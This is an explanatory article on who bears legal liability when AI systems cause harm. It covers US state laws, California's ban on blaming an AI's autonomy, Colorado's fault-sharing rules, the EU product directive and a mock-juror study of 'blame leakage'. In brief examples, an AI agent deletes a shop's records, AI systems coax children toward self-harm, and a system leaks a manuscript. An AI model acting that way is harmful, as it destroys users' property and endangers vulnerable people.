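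The decision does not bind other courts, but some American states have barred machines from being defendants by denying them legal personhood. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and both laws also cover animals and inanimate objects. Utah's law applies to the same kind of AI system that the state allows to write prescriptions. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. That declaration would not determine whether the systems can feel. Legislators also don't need it to keep machines from being sued, because companies are legal persons even though they cannot feel, so legal personhood does not depend on feeling.

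### Laws against blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed the law as a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), named after the bill, cites Moffatt's case as an attempt at this defence but reports no case in which it had succeeded.

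*AB 316* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, justifies the ban on the grounds that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". Johnson would agree. But the legislature could make companies pay whether or not a machine can be a moral agent, so it did not have to settle that question.

The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, however, spoke of AI as an agent. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she described cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", and coaxing is something one does on purpose. She said this while celebrating a law that stops companies from shifting blame to AI. A person can consistently use mental language for what a system did and hold its makers responsible for it.

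The final version of the ban expressly allows evidence about what caused a harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. In May 2025, the committee expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might keep out such evidence. Senators then amended it in September.

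If the furniture shop sued the maker of its AI agent in California, the maker could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the records. It could still say that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion. This is Matthias's argument about learning machines, and it can defeat a negligence claim, which generally requires a foreseeable harm. The shop would have a good reply, because an agent with permission to delete files may obviously delete the wrong ones, but victims of more unusual accidents may not have one.

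Colorado has gone on to specify how companies should share the fault. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026 to replace an earlier AI law, covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care from 1 January 2027. If an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts will decide how much its developer and the business that used it were each at fault. The developer is liable only if the business used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, and using an automated system is no excuse for breaking the law.

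For example, if a landlord's screening program rejects tenants because of their race, a court might put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the landlord, but it could not assign any to the program. The act also requires businesses to tell people when they use such a system. Its rules for dividing fault apply only to discrimination claims, so they would not help the shop recover the cost of its lost records.

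The European Union has taken a third approach, under which victims do not have to show that anyone was careless. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it was defective. A manufacturer of one of Matthias's learning machines could therefore be liable even if it had not been negligent. But the directive protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the furniture shop would again have to seek compensation another way.

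### Where jurors put the machine's share

Under these laws, a machine cannot be at fault, but the laws do not control what a juror does with the blame the machine would have received. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with 199 American mock jurors, who each judged two of four invented lawsuits. The lawsuits involved a criminal who used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man who damaged his kidneys on a weight-loss plan, an unpublished novel that leaked, and a business that lost its data.

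The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that developed and ran it, and the system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Jurors faulted the system in almost 40% of verdicts about the novel and the lost data, where it had clearly contributed to the harm. They did so in 16% of verdicts about the kidnapping, where nobody could show that the criminal had used the AI's recording, and in 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, where the AI had recommended seeing a doctor.

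The fault jurors assigned to the system correlated only weakly with how much of a mind they saw in the AI they use in daily life. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a true correlation of 0.3 or more. But two thirds of the jurors scored AI at zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in perceived experience to correlate with blame. Answers to the two questions about mental agency, on planning and self-control, were also not very consistent with each other.

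The jurors' training may be an even better explanation. Before judging anything, they had to learn three tests of fault: whether a party had taken less than reasonable care, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, and whether reasonable observers could have foreseen it, regardless of what the party itself knew. None of these tests requires a mind, so a juror who applied them faithfully had no reason to ask what the system thought or felt. The result is therefore better evidence about how people assign legal fault than about whether they blame a machine more when they see a mind in it.

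Three jurors in the case of the leaked novel show what could happen to the machine's share. A novelist had emailed the manuscript to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to the AI system to get feedback. The company used the upload as training data, other users extracted long passages, and the novelist lost a $100,000 book deal. All three jurors began with the same verdict, which gave the system 15% of the fault, but they ended with different ones:

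| | Novelist (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the machine's whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C more than doubled the novelist's share and reduced the company's. If compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault, the novelist would receive up to $90,000 under Juror A's verdict and up to $75,000 under Juror C's.

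Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user, and count it in two ways. The stricter count uses Juror A's verdict as its baseline, so any of the system's fault that the company does not absorb is a leak. On this count, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The more lenient count uses Juror B's verdict as its baseline, so a leak is only what the victim or user receives beyond a proportional increase. On this count, fault leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), excluding two that had given the system all of the fault. Juror B's verdict is therefore a leak only on the stricter count, while Juror C's is a leak on both.

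American law has a precedent for each standard. When one of several wrongdoers cannot pay, courts often scale up the remaining shares. When one is an employee, they add the employee's share to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64%. The AI system is more like the employee than an unrelated wrongdoer who cannot pay, because the company chose to use it and profits from it. This favours the stricter standard.

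The 73% may still be somewhat too high. About 25 of the 97 verdicts came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so jurors had good reason not to give the company the machine's share. Even if fault leaked in all of those, it also leaked in at least 46 of the other 72. A more serious weakness is that no group of jurors divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list. Some jurors may have changed their verdicts simply because they had thought about the case again.

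The jurors were also unusual in that they all had university degrees and decided alone, for pay, without any jury-room discussion. Real jurors could not assign a percentage of the blame to the machine, so any blame they felt towards it would shift to the other parties, and this shift would not be visible in the verdict.

In the last round, jurors learned how their percentages of fault would determine the payout. Some learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with half or more of the fault receives nothing. This seldom changed their findings. Verdicts crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 cases when jurors knew about it, and in 3 of 131 when they did not. One juror who crossed it lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

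Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect full compensation from either. The EU directive has such a rule for companies liable for the same damage, but Colorado's act does not. The rule would help the novelist if Juror C's verdict stood and the editor had no money, because the company would have to pay the editor's 45% as well as its own 30%. It would not restore the 15 points that Juror C added to the novelist's own share.
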